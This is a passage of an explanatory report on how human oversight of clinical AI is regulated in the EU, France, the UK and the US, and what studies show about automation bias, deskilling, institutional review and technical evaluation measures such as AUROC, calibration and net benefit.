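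The full Parliament was due to vote in its session of 14 to 17 December, after which it can negotiate with the Council. Until the two agree on a text, devices stay under the AI Act and the August 2028 date still applies.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

In the meantime, the main EU rule that can require a human decision about a patient is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Renner and colleagues give medical examples, such as deciding who gets treated first or starting a treatment.

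Where a decision relies on health data, Article 22 allows exceptions only if the patient has given explicit consent or EU or national law allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Both exceptions require safeguards. Renner and colleagues conclude that neither is available for care in France. They find no law that authorises automated decisions there, and they consider consent generally unsuitable, partly because patients and professionals are not on an equal footing. Their conclusion about consent is more cautious than the GDPR, which does not forbid a hospital to ask for it. But French medical law supports their conclusion, because patients make decisions about their health together with a professional, and doctors may not give up their professional independence in any form.

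A hospital's software may be making an automated decision in the legal sense even if it only calculates a score and a person decides what to do. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay a loan, and a bank refused someone credit after receiving such a score. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in case C-634/21 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan.

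A hospital might have one free intensive-care bed and a deterioration score that ranks the patients who might need it. If the doctor on duty always gives the bed to the top-ranked patient, the ranking may count as the decision even though she signs the transfer, but probably not if she examines the patients and sometimes chooses differently. Renner and colleagues interpret the Court's ruling to mean that human intervention must go beyond simple validation. That is a reasonable extension of the ruling, although the judges were deciding when a score counts as a decision and did not set a standard for checking scores.

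A person subject to an automated decision can also ask how it was made. In February 2025, the Court ruled in case C-203/22 that the explanation must be relevant, transparent, intelligible and accessible.

According to Renner and colleagues, Article 22 ensures respect for people's rights, while human control under Article 14 ensures quality and safety of use. If a doctor reads every X-ray herself before deciding, Article 22 does not apply to the hospital, but Article 14 still applies to the design of the fracture tool. A program that turned patients away from a clinic with no human involvement could breach Article 22 even if its decisions were always correct, because the right does not depend on the quality of the decision.

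Article 14 of the AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems. But neither Article 14 nor Article 22 of the GDPR gives patients any part in overseeing a system. Article 22 lets patients object to a decision about them, but at most the hospital must have someone reconsider that one case.

Article 22 may also change, because the Commission proposed new wording for it in November 2025. Member states agreed their position on the wider GDPR reform in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will start once Parliament has agreed its own position.

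### The French guide and the missing standard

HAS and CNIL tried to turn these rules into instructions for hospitals in the guide they adopted in November. The February draft states that no standard yet exists for how to carry out human control, and that hospitals must adapt it case by case. It leaves open whether the supervisor should be involved in the patient's care or come from outside, what qualifications the supervisor needs, when the check should take place, and whether someone should review every case or only a selection.

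Under the draft, the professional in charge of a patient must supervise the use of AI in decisions about that patient's care, and must have the training, information and means to do it properly, however well the system has been scientifically validated. Where a decision has a major effect on care, such as leading to an invasive procedure, Renner and colleagues recommend human review of every result. For non-clinical uses, they accept a lighter check of sensitive cases. Neither recommendation covers clinical uses with a modest effect, such as drafting a note about a routine visit. Screening programmes in which nobody reads the images that the software has cleared also appear to breach current rules, according to the draft.

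Without a standard, a hospital can argue that a committee, a named doctor or a monthly sample is proportionate human control, but it will learn whether an inspector or a court agrees only after something has gone wrong. The advice to review every result is clear, but it measures control by the number of outputs a person has looked at, and a doctor could look at all of them without correcting any.

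### Clinical safety officers in the United Kingdom

England has a more definite rule about who is responsible. Two NHS standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy it, each require a clinical safety officer. The officer, a registered clinician trained in clinical risk management, oversees the analysis of what could go wrong and approves the safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough to use. In April 2025, NHS England confirmed in guidance that both standards apply to software that records consultations and drafts notes.

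The officer examines the hazards of a whole system, so the job is closer to a human warranty committee's than to a treating clinician's. For the fracture tool, the officer might list "the tool misses a fracture and the doctor sends the patient home" as a hazard and require a radiologist to read every X-ray the next morning. The standards do not require patients to take part. An officer who has never experienced the effects of a false alarm may give it less weight than a patient would.

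In September 2025 the medicines regulator, the MHRA, launched the National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new regulatory framework. It gave patients a voice by appointing England's Patient Safety Commissioner as deputy chair. But the commission advises on national rules and doesn't review cases from individual systems, so a hospital can't rely on it to meet the hospital's own duties.

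### Independent review in the United States

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a clinician's decisions is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued revised guidance on these conditions in January 2026.

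A program that compares a prescription with a published guideline and shows the doctor the relevant passage might qualify for the exemption. The fracture detector cannot, because the law excludes software that analyses medical images.

In the EU, a system's high-risk status triggers a duty to provide human oversight, whereas in the United States the possibility of human review can exempt a program from device regulation. The exemption depends on what the software is for and what it shows the doctor. A provider does not have to prove that doctors in a busy clinic actually read the guideline.

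Some states regulate human review more directly when an insurer refuses to pay for care. In California, since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny coverage for treatment as medically unnecessary, and an insurer may not leave that decision to an AI tool. An Arizona law that took effect in the summer of 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

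Like Article 22 of the GDPR, these laws protect one person against one decision, and they require a doctor to review the software's output. They do not set a minimum time for the review. If a medical director agreed with the software in every case, the signed refusals would look the same whether the director had read every file carefully or none of them.

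## Can the treating clinician catch the system's errors?

A clinician's signature shows that she accepted the system's output, but not that she would have noticed a mistake in it. To notice one, she needs information to check the output against, time to use it, and enough skill to reach the right answer herself. She also needs the authority to act on that answer. And she has to judge independently, meaning her view of the patient would be the same if the system had given a different output.

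A second check adds little unless it is independent of the first. Suppose the fracture tool misses 100 of every 1,000 fractures, and an emergency doctor working alone misses 200. If her misses are unrelated to the tool's, she will find 80 of the 100 fractures it missed, and only 20 patients will go home with an untreated fracture. If she stops looking whenever the tool leaves an X-ray unmarked, all 100 will go home untreated. In real departments the number falls somewhere in between, partly because hairline cracks are hard for both the doctor and the tool to detect.

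### Errors that one patient cannot reveal

Some errors are easy to catch with the right information. In the French draft guide, Renner and colleagues advise against letting a medical secretary validate a software-drafted note, because someone who was not at the consultation can't tell what the software invented. The doctor who was there can recognise invented details, at least while she remembers the conversation.

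A doctor using a risk score often can't tell when it has missed a case. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers compared its alerts with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor could examine the patient after each alert and dismiss the false ones, but the missed cases produced no alert to prompt an examination. Because clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, they could have checked them for years without anyone learning how poor the model was.

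The review also covers an audit of software that chose patients for extra care, using past health spending as a stand-in for illness. American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software selected too few Black patients. In the auditors' simulation, ranking patients by a direct measure of illness raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor looking at one patient's score had no reason to object, since the score predicted spending accurately.

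### Doctors who received wrong advice

Most of the experiments concern errors that a doctor could in principle have caught. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol of a trial designed to measure automation bias among 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. A randomly chosen half received the model's own recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

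Assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which version of the advice each doctor had seen. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average score of 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

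These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors offered flawed advice scored about 23 points lower on the cases with errors. The effect on doctors who actually read the wrong advice may have been larger, because NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

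But no group in this trial worked without AI. Doctors who ignored ChatGPT would probably also have scored below a group that had good answers, so part of the gap reflects the lack of those answers rather than the effect of misleading advice. Two other experiments did measure accuracy without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations pushed accuracy below that baseline.

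In the other, an older vignette study called *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written histories and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A model of ordinary quality raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. A deliberately biased model, for example one made to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points.

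Dratsch and colleagues (2023) did the best-known experiment of this kind, with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

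| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The size of the drop is a poor guide to daily practice. Sánchez points out that software in clinical use errs far less often than 12 times in 40, and that nobody's treatment depended on the answers in the study. A radiologist deciding whether to send a real patient home might look longer. But the radiologist might also look less closely, because months of correct suggestions would give more reason to trust the software than Dratsch's readers had after ten.

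Clinicians can also be misled when the software fails to mark something. In an eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers each read 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the software failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. This kind of error matters most for the fracture tool, because an unmarked X-ray gives the doctor nothing to disagree with. The study was small, and the researchers chose a test set with unusually many errors.

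Wrong advice from a person can mislead doctors too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice either to an AI system or to a human expert, and physicians did about equally badly in both cases. A second opinion from a colleague has the same weakness if the doctor hears it before forming her own. The obvious remedy is to have her read the X-ray before she sees the boxes, but this takes longer, and many hospitals buy the tool to save time.

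Doctors do not simply copy whatever a model writes, though. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some real patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from the specialists' notes whether a patient had used the chatbot, and it did little better than chance. The notes would look the same if the doctors had weighed the chatbot's assessment carefully, ignored it, or already agreed with it. The researchers planted no errors in the assessments, so the trial cannot show whether the specialists would have caught one.

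### Time and authority

The Pakistani doctors had twelve and a half minutes per case and were free to disregard ChatGPT. Dratsch's radiologists could also give any rating they liked. Doctors in both studies still accepted wrong advice, although they had full authority to reject it and those in the Pakistani trial had much more time than a busy emergency department allows. This doesn't show that time and authority are unimportant, because none of these experiments varied them. A study of their effect could give some doctors thirty seconds per image and others five minutes, or require some to explain each disagreement to a senior colleague.

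Fear of liability may also discourage clinicians from using their formal authority to overrule the system. Sánchez explains that a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information. A clinician who is unsure may reasonably feel that agreeing with the system is easier to defend.

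Renner and colleagues want hospitals to guarantee explicitly that practitioners are free to decide against the AI. They also suggest a procedure for disagreements, which may require the doctor to record in the patient's file why she departed from the result. That would help anyone who later looks for faults in the system. But if she has to write down her reasons only when she disagrees, agreeing becomes the quicker option at the end of a long shift. In an opinion article that Sánchez cites, Sokol recommends that clinicians be able to justify accepting a recommendation as well as rejecting it, and that they record their justification. This is fairer, but it adds paperwork.

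### Explanations, training and warnings

Explanations have done little to help doctors catch errors. Jabbour and colleagues showed some clinicians heat maps of the areas on the X-ray that had most influenced the model. The biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, compared with 11.3 without the heat maps, and so small a difference could easily be chance. One reason may be that a heat map shows where the model's evidence came from but not whether it is good evidence. Sánchez adds that software usually computes such explanations after the prediction, as an approximation, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same result. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that an explanation sometimes increases trust in a wrong recommendation.

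In the Pakistani trial, the system's errors still misled doctors who had taken a 20-hour training course. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. A hospital might still find such a course worthwhile, but a certificate would not prove that its doctors can supervise the system.

Warnings about particular cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a percentage and a traffic light showing how accurate the advice was likely to be. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

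The ratings in this trial came from three other language models, so the help doctors received was not independent human judgement. The ratings will also fail to flag any mistake that all the models share, as might happen if they learned from the same faulty textbook. Half of the advice in the trial was wrong, so a red light was often justified. In a clinic where one recommendation in fifty is wrong, most red lights might be false alarms, and doctors could learn to ignore them.

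### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

A doctor who can't find a fracture without the tool can't correct its errors. The main evidence that skill may fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark adenomas on the screen. It compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

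The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, so roughly 39 people may have left with an adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found. The researchers told The Hospitalist that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study used past records and didn't assign patients at random, so the decline may have other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, and that the heavier workload may have caused the decline. Of the 1,382 later patients, 648 had no AI and 734 did, and the doctors may have reserved the software for patients who seemed more likely to have growths. The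 researchers adjusted for age and sex, but that can't remove every such difference between the groups.

The researchers were surprised that the fall was larger in centres with higher starting rates. This could mean good doctors have more skill to lose. Chance would also produce this pattern, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to have a more ordinary three months next, with or without AI.

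A Norwegian trial points the other way. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

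| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times the odds in the first, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but is consistent with a smaller loss of skill.

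The Norwegian trial is the better designed of the two because the researchers planned it in advance and followed the same doctors through every phase. But some of the inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one of them only 14. They also had about two years to improve with practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The trial's measure also leaves out growths under 5 mm, which are among those that software most helps doctors find. If doctors had stopped noticing very small growths, this would have shown in the Polish study's results but not in the Norwegian trial's.

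AI may even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later independent work of six doctors, some of whom had trained with the software, and concluded that the training had improved their work. However, six doctors are too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent.

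Given these studies, hospitals should treat loss of skill as a risk to measure, for example by switching the tool off for an occasional session, rather than assume that it will happen.

### Where clinician and system together do better

Some of the largest trials in medical AI show doctors doing better with the software than without it. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Swedish breast screening either to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez gives the results:

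| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The reading workload also fell by 44%. The difference in cancers found between screening rounds was small enough to be chance, but it is reassuring, because an AI-supported programme that missed dangerous cancers would probably have more cancers appear between rounds. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the additional cancers detected would never have caused harm.

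Colonoscopy software has also helped. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, report that in 12 English hospitals the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 48.4% to 56.6%. But much of the gain is in small growths. In a Spanish screening programme, doctors found advanced growths in 34.8% of colonoscopies with AI and 34.6% without. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, which covers about 17,600 colonoscopies, also reports more adenomas with AI but no more advanced ones.

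Physicians and models have worked together less well in diagnosis from written cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians, some of whom had access to GPT-4, a model that is now several generations old. Those with access had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. So physicians can follow a model when it is wrong and gain almost nothing from it when it is right. The researchers suggested that the physicians had written poor prompts or had dismissed correct suggestions that clashed with their first impression, but did not test either explanation.

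Sánchez hypothesizes that clinicians catch errors more reliably when the system's output is easier to check, which would explain most of these results. A doctor can check a mark on a bowel wall just by looking at the spot, but testing a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes nearly as much thought as making one from scratch. If Sánchez is right, a single clinician should be better at catching a fracture tool's false boxes than the errors in a language model's list of possible diseases. The clinician would still be bad at catching fractures that the tool leaves unmarked, since checking for those means searching the whole image.

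Better results with AI don't show that clinicians caught the system's errors. In the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers than radiologists without it, but this would also happen if the software contributed most of the extra finds and the radiologists rarely corrected it. A hospital can therefore have good reasons to buy a system even if it has little reason to rely on its doctors to catch the system's errors.

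### Screening images that nobody reads

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial. Software sorted the mammograms by risk, and two radiologists read those with the highest scores while one read the rest. This reduced the reading workload by removing the second reading for most mammograms, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if no radiologist read them.

Some software checks for retinal damage without a specialist reviewing its results at the point of care. Sánchez describes a trial of one such system in 900 people with diabetes, in which its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. At that sensitivity, about 13 of every 100 patients with retinal damage would get a false all-clear, with no specialist there to question it.

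A radiologist who knows that software has marked nothing on an image would probably miss most of the cancers it overlooked, which strengthens the case for leaving those images unread. Suppose that software calls 7,000 of 10,000 mammograms normal, and that ten of the 7,000 show a cancer that a reader could see. Based on the British eye-tracking study, a radiologist would find about seven of the ten if she read the images without the software, but about four if she knew that it had marked nothing. She would probably find fewer than four in practice, because missed cancers were common in that study, whereas here she would see one in every 700 images.

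Reading the 7,000 images at thirty seconds each would take her 58 hours. A programme short of radiologists might save more lives by using those hours to read the 3,000 images that the software did not clear, or to invite women who have never come for screening. But the reading would matter a great deal to the four women whose cancers she would have found, and they have no say in how the programme uses the time.

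French hospitals probably cannot make this trade now, because the February draft treats unread images as an apparent breach of the rules on automated decisions. Renner and colleagues think the legal risk is even greater when the system replaces a well-established practice. They still see an opportunity for large-scale screening and do not oppose the idea in principle, but they call for a democratic and ethical debate on what society wants to allow.

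They also set conditions, all of which would have to be met. The organisation using the software would need to arrange care around it, choose a suitable system with a limit on false negatives and false positives, and monitor the rate of false negatives over time and the effects of false positives on patients. There would need to be an organised national strategy that does not widen inequalities in care. The professional bodies, the specialties concerned and patient representatives would have to give their opinion. The State would also have to consider whether ONIAM, the public office that compensates people for no-fault medical accidents, should compensate those harmed by a wrong result.

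The condition on false negatives is hard to meet because checking a random sample of the unread images would reveal almost nothing. If ten cancers lie among 7,000 unread images, a sample of 500 will contain fewer than one on average. The programme would have to count the women later found to have cancer, so it could check the software only a year or two after the harm.

The draft asks for more than simple validation, but a radiologist who clicks quickly through 7,000 images the system cleared might still make the programme look lawful while finding hardly any of the cancers in them.

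### Green's argument against relying on an overseer

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, worked out the general form of this worry in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms used by public bodies, and argued as follows:

1. The policies assume that people can oversee an algorithm's decisions effectively.
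2. The empirical evidence suggests that they cannot do so reliably.
3. The policies therefore offer a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms.
4. When such an algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can shift the blame to the person who was supposed to supervise it.

Green's alternative is institutional oversight. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight will work. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public or its representatives had reviewed and approved this justification. A hospital could no longer assume that its doctors will catch the errors until something shows otherwise. It would first have to test whether they do, perhaps by planting wrong boxes in a set of old X-rays.

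The clinical experiments give the second premise considerable support. Trained doctors with time to think followed wrong advice, and screening readers missed more of the cancers the software failed to mark than they did when reading without it. But "cannot do so reliably" covers a wide range of error-detection rates. Dratsch's most experienced radiologists still gave the correct rating for almost half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, and a safeguard that catches that many errors may be well worth keeping. The evidence of harm also comes from small or artificial studies, while the evidence of benefit comes from large trials. Sánchez cautions that this imbalance may reflect the questions researchers designed their trials to answer.

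The experiments provide no evidence about false security, because none of them looked at why a hospital bought a system. MASAI also shows that a system with imperfect overseers can still be better than the care it replaces. Green was writing about government decisions, such as who receives a benefit, which may have no agreed measure of a good outcome. Breast screening does have one, so a programme can find out whether women are better off.

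Renner and colleagues want to prevent a "dilution" of responsibility by reminding everyone that the final decision remains human, and under the draft doctors answer even for how much autonomy they allow the tool. An emergency doctor would then be fully responsible for missing a fracture that the tool left unmarked, even though having the tool may have made her more likely to miss it. Sánchez cites Sokol's report that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, and that Britain's medical regulator has received referrals about doctors misusing AI. These few claims can't show who will be held responsible, and a court could still find the hospital or the provider liable.

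The sepsis model is the best clinical evidence for institutional review, because a comparison across thousands of hospital stays revealed failures that bedside checks had not. But researchers with data made that comparison, so it leaves open whether clinicians and patient representatives need to take part. Green demands public approval for a different reason: the people who will live with a system should have a say in whether anyone uses it, a claim that no reading experiment could confirm or refute.

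## What a technical check settles and what it leaves to judgement

The comparison that revealed the sepsis model's flaws was a technical check, which measures a system's performance, robustness or security against stated criteria. It counted the model's errors but could not show how many false alerts a ward should tolerate for each case of sepsis the model catches.

### What the check contains

Discrimination is how well a system separates ill people from healthy ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ill person has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A useless system gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant.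 Its AUROC among 894 women was 0.91. The AUROC depends only on how the system ranks people, so it would stay the same if a programmer divided all of ADNEX's estimates by 100, even though women at very high risk would then seem safe.

A calibration test checks whether predicted risks match actual rates, for example whether about 10 in every 100 people given a 10% risk turn out to be ill. The ovarian tumour model ADNEX ranked 894 women well by risk, but they had 23% more cancers than it had predicted. This matters whenever a doctor acts on the number itself, because a woman whose true risk is just over 10% may appear to be below a 10% threshold.

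Subgroup results give these measurements separately for different kinds of patient. Suppose the fracture tool finds 95% of fractures in adults but only 60% in children, and one fracture in ten is a child's. Its overall sensitivity is 91.5%, and someone who saw only that figure would not know that the tool performs much worse in children.

Robustness means that results hold up when conditions change, for example when an image is blurred or a blood test is missing. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, cites a pneumonia detector that had learned peculiarities of particular hospitals. It did well in internal tests, but its performance varied widely from one hospital to another. Security is about whether an outsider could read patient data or alter the system's outputs. The ITU includes security in what should be documented before performance testing begins, although documentation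 is weaker evidence of security than a failed attempt to break in.

Guidance on evaluating clinical AI often omits performance measures. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026) reviewed 46 frameworks, most of them meant for research. Only 31.8% reported technical measures such as AUROC or sensitivity, and 15.9% gave clinical indicators such as calibration.

A full technical check is the best way to find out how many patients a tool misses, whether a new version is better than the old one, and how much worse the tool's results are for children than for adults. An analyst can measure these things, while committee members pooling their impressions would be guessing.

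### Choosing between two settings

Suppose doctors use software to screen 10,000 people for a cancer that 200 of them have, and offer a biopsy to everyone it flags. The software has two settings.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 85% |
| Specificity | 80% | 93% |
| Cancers found | 190 | 170 |
| Cancers missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 1,960 | 686 |

Setting A finds 20 more patients than setting B but raises 1,274 more false alarms, about 64 for each extra patient found. Comparing how often each setting is right does not help in choosing between them. B is right for 92.8% of people and A for 80.3%, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right for 98% while finding no patients.

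Net benefit puts both kinds of error on one scale:

net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × p/(1−p)

Here TP is the number of ill people the system flags, FP is the number of false alarms, N is the number of people screened, and p is the lowest risk at which one would act. Someone who would have a biopsy only if the risk were 1% or above accepts up to 99 unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer, so each false alarm counts 1/99 as much as a cancer found. For someone who would act only at 5% or above, the limit is 19 unnecessary biopsies, and each false alarm counts 1/19 as much.

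At p = 1%, the net benefit of A is 0.0190 − 0.1960 × 1/99, or 0.0170. The other results follow in the same way.

| Risk at which one would act | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B | Better setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0170 | 0.0163 | A |
| 5% | 0.0087 | 0.0134 | B |

Both settings also have a higher net benefit than the two simplest policies, offering a biopsy to nobody (zero) or to everybody (0.0101 at 1%, and below zero at 5%).

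The two settings use the same score with different thresholds, so A flags everyone B flags plus another 1,294 people. Twenty of those extra people, about 1.5%, have cancer. The choice between A and B therefore depends on whether people with an average risk of 1.5% should have a biopsy. The measurements are the same in both rows of the table, and only p differs. Choosing p means judging how bad an unnecessary biopsy is compared with a missed cancer.

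Experts can disagree widely about such a choice. Guidance often recommends acting on ADNEX at a risk of 10%, but clinicians consulted by researchers in different countries suggested reasonable thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. At 5%, surgeons would accept up to 19 unnecessary major operations for each cancer they treated, compared with up to three for every two cancers at 40%. Van Calster and colleagues want medical arguments to determine the threshold, and they note that how much each error matters can vary with the patient's preferences, the health system and even the clinician.

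Developers sometimes choose by a statistical rule instead. The Youden index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which gives 0.75 for A and 0.78 for B, so B is chosen. This rule gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, so it is not neutral. In effect, it sets p to the share of people who are ill, here 2%, regardless of the harms of a biopsy.

*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* simulated software that clears mammograms so that no radiologist has to read them. At the threshold chosen by the Youden index, the software would have saved 85,220 readings and missed 223 cancers. At a more cautious threshold, it would have saved 41,127 readings and missed 49 cancers. Compared with the cautious threshold, the first would have missed one more cancer for about every 253 additional readings saved. These are gross counts, and the adjusted ones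 are lower. The researchers recommend neither threshold, because they aimed to show how a screening programme could measure the trade-off.

Net benefit works only when an estimated risk leads to a definite action. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) warns against using it as a general measure for free text or open-ended dialogue. For software that drafts consultation notes, Ko (2026) emphasises other controls, including tracing statements to their source and having a person verify them. A hospital could count invented allergies and omitted symptoms in a sample of notes, but would still have to decide which error is worse.

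### When the system predicts the wrong thing

A system can do well on all these measures and still predict the wrong outcome. The best-known example is the American software that used health spending as a stand-in for illness and so selected too few Black patients for extra care, as Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the software predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. A technical check that compared the two groups using cost as the correct answer could therefore have found nothing wrong.

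A later analysis of the same case, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), also found a disparity by sex. It compared two models that differed only in their target. The model trained on cost overestimated women's number of illnesses by 0.73 more than men's, while the model trained on illness showed no such gap. A check for racial differences alone would have missed this gap.

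The fault can be harder to see when the target is medical. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studied models that use electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to look for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden drop in blood flow to the heart muscle. Doctors confirm the condition by threading a tube into the heart's arteries, but only in patients they select for the test. The researchers trained three models on these patients to predict who would have a stent or bypass operation within ten days. Among tested patients, the models reached an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770.

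The researchers then tried the models on emergency patients whose doctors had ordered neither this test nor a stress test, and compared the models' scores with which patients had a major cardiac event within 30 days. The AUROC was between 0.381 and 0.478, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

This happens because of how doctors choose whom to test. Some forms of the syndrome, such as unstable angina, can leave the ECG looking normal. When a doctor tests a patient with a normal ECG, it is usually because of something not included in the model's data, such as the patient's symptoms or a blood result. A normal ECG can therefore accompany hidden disease in tested patients. The model learns to treat it as a warning sign, even though it mostly indicates lower risk in untested patients.

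A model trained only on unstable angina ranked the untested patients almost backwards. Among the tenth of patients it scored lowest, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% among the tenth it scored highest. For a model trained on acutely blocked arteries, which show up more clearly on an ECG, the figures were 2.7% and 30.5%.

These were research models, not products in use, and a cardiac event within 30 days is only a rough sign that doctors had missed the syndrome. But all three of the original models also did worse than chance at predicting deaths. A cardiologist on a committee might have asked which patients supplied the training data and whether an ECG can show the disease at all. Those questions would have led to the right test, but Schubert and colleagues had to take measurements in untested patients to show that the ranking had reversed.

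Statistical tools can help people compare targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies one to the spending case, using data from 1,024 patients, and reports that it could identify the least biased of three candidates: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) deals with models that pass a test on an acceptable outcome but also predict one they should not be used to predict. A person must first propose the candidates for the first method and name the forbidden outcome for the second.

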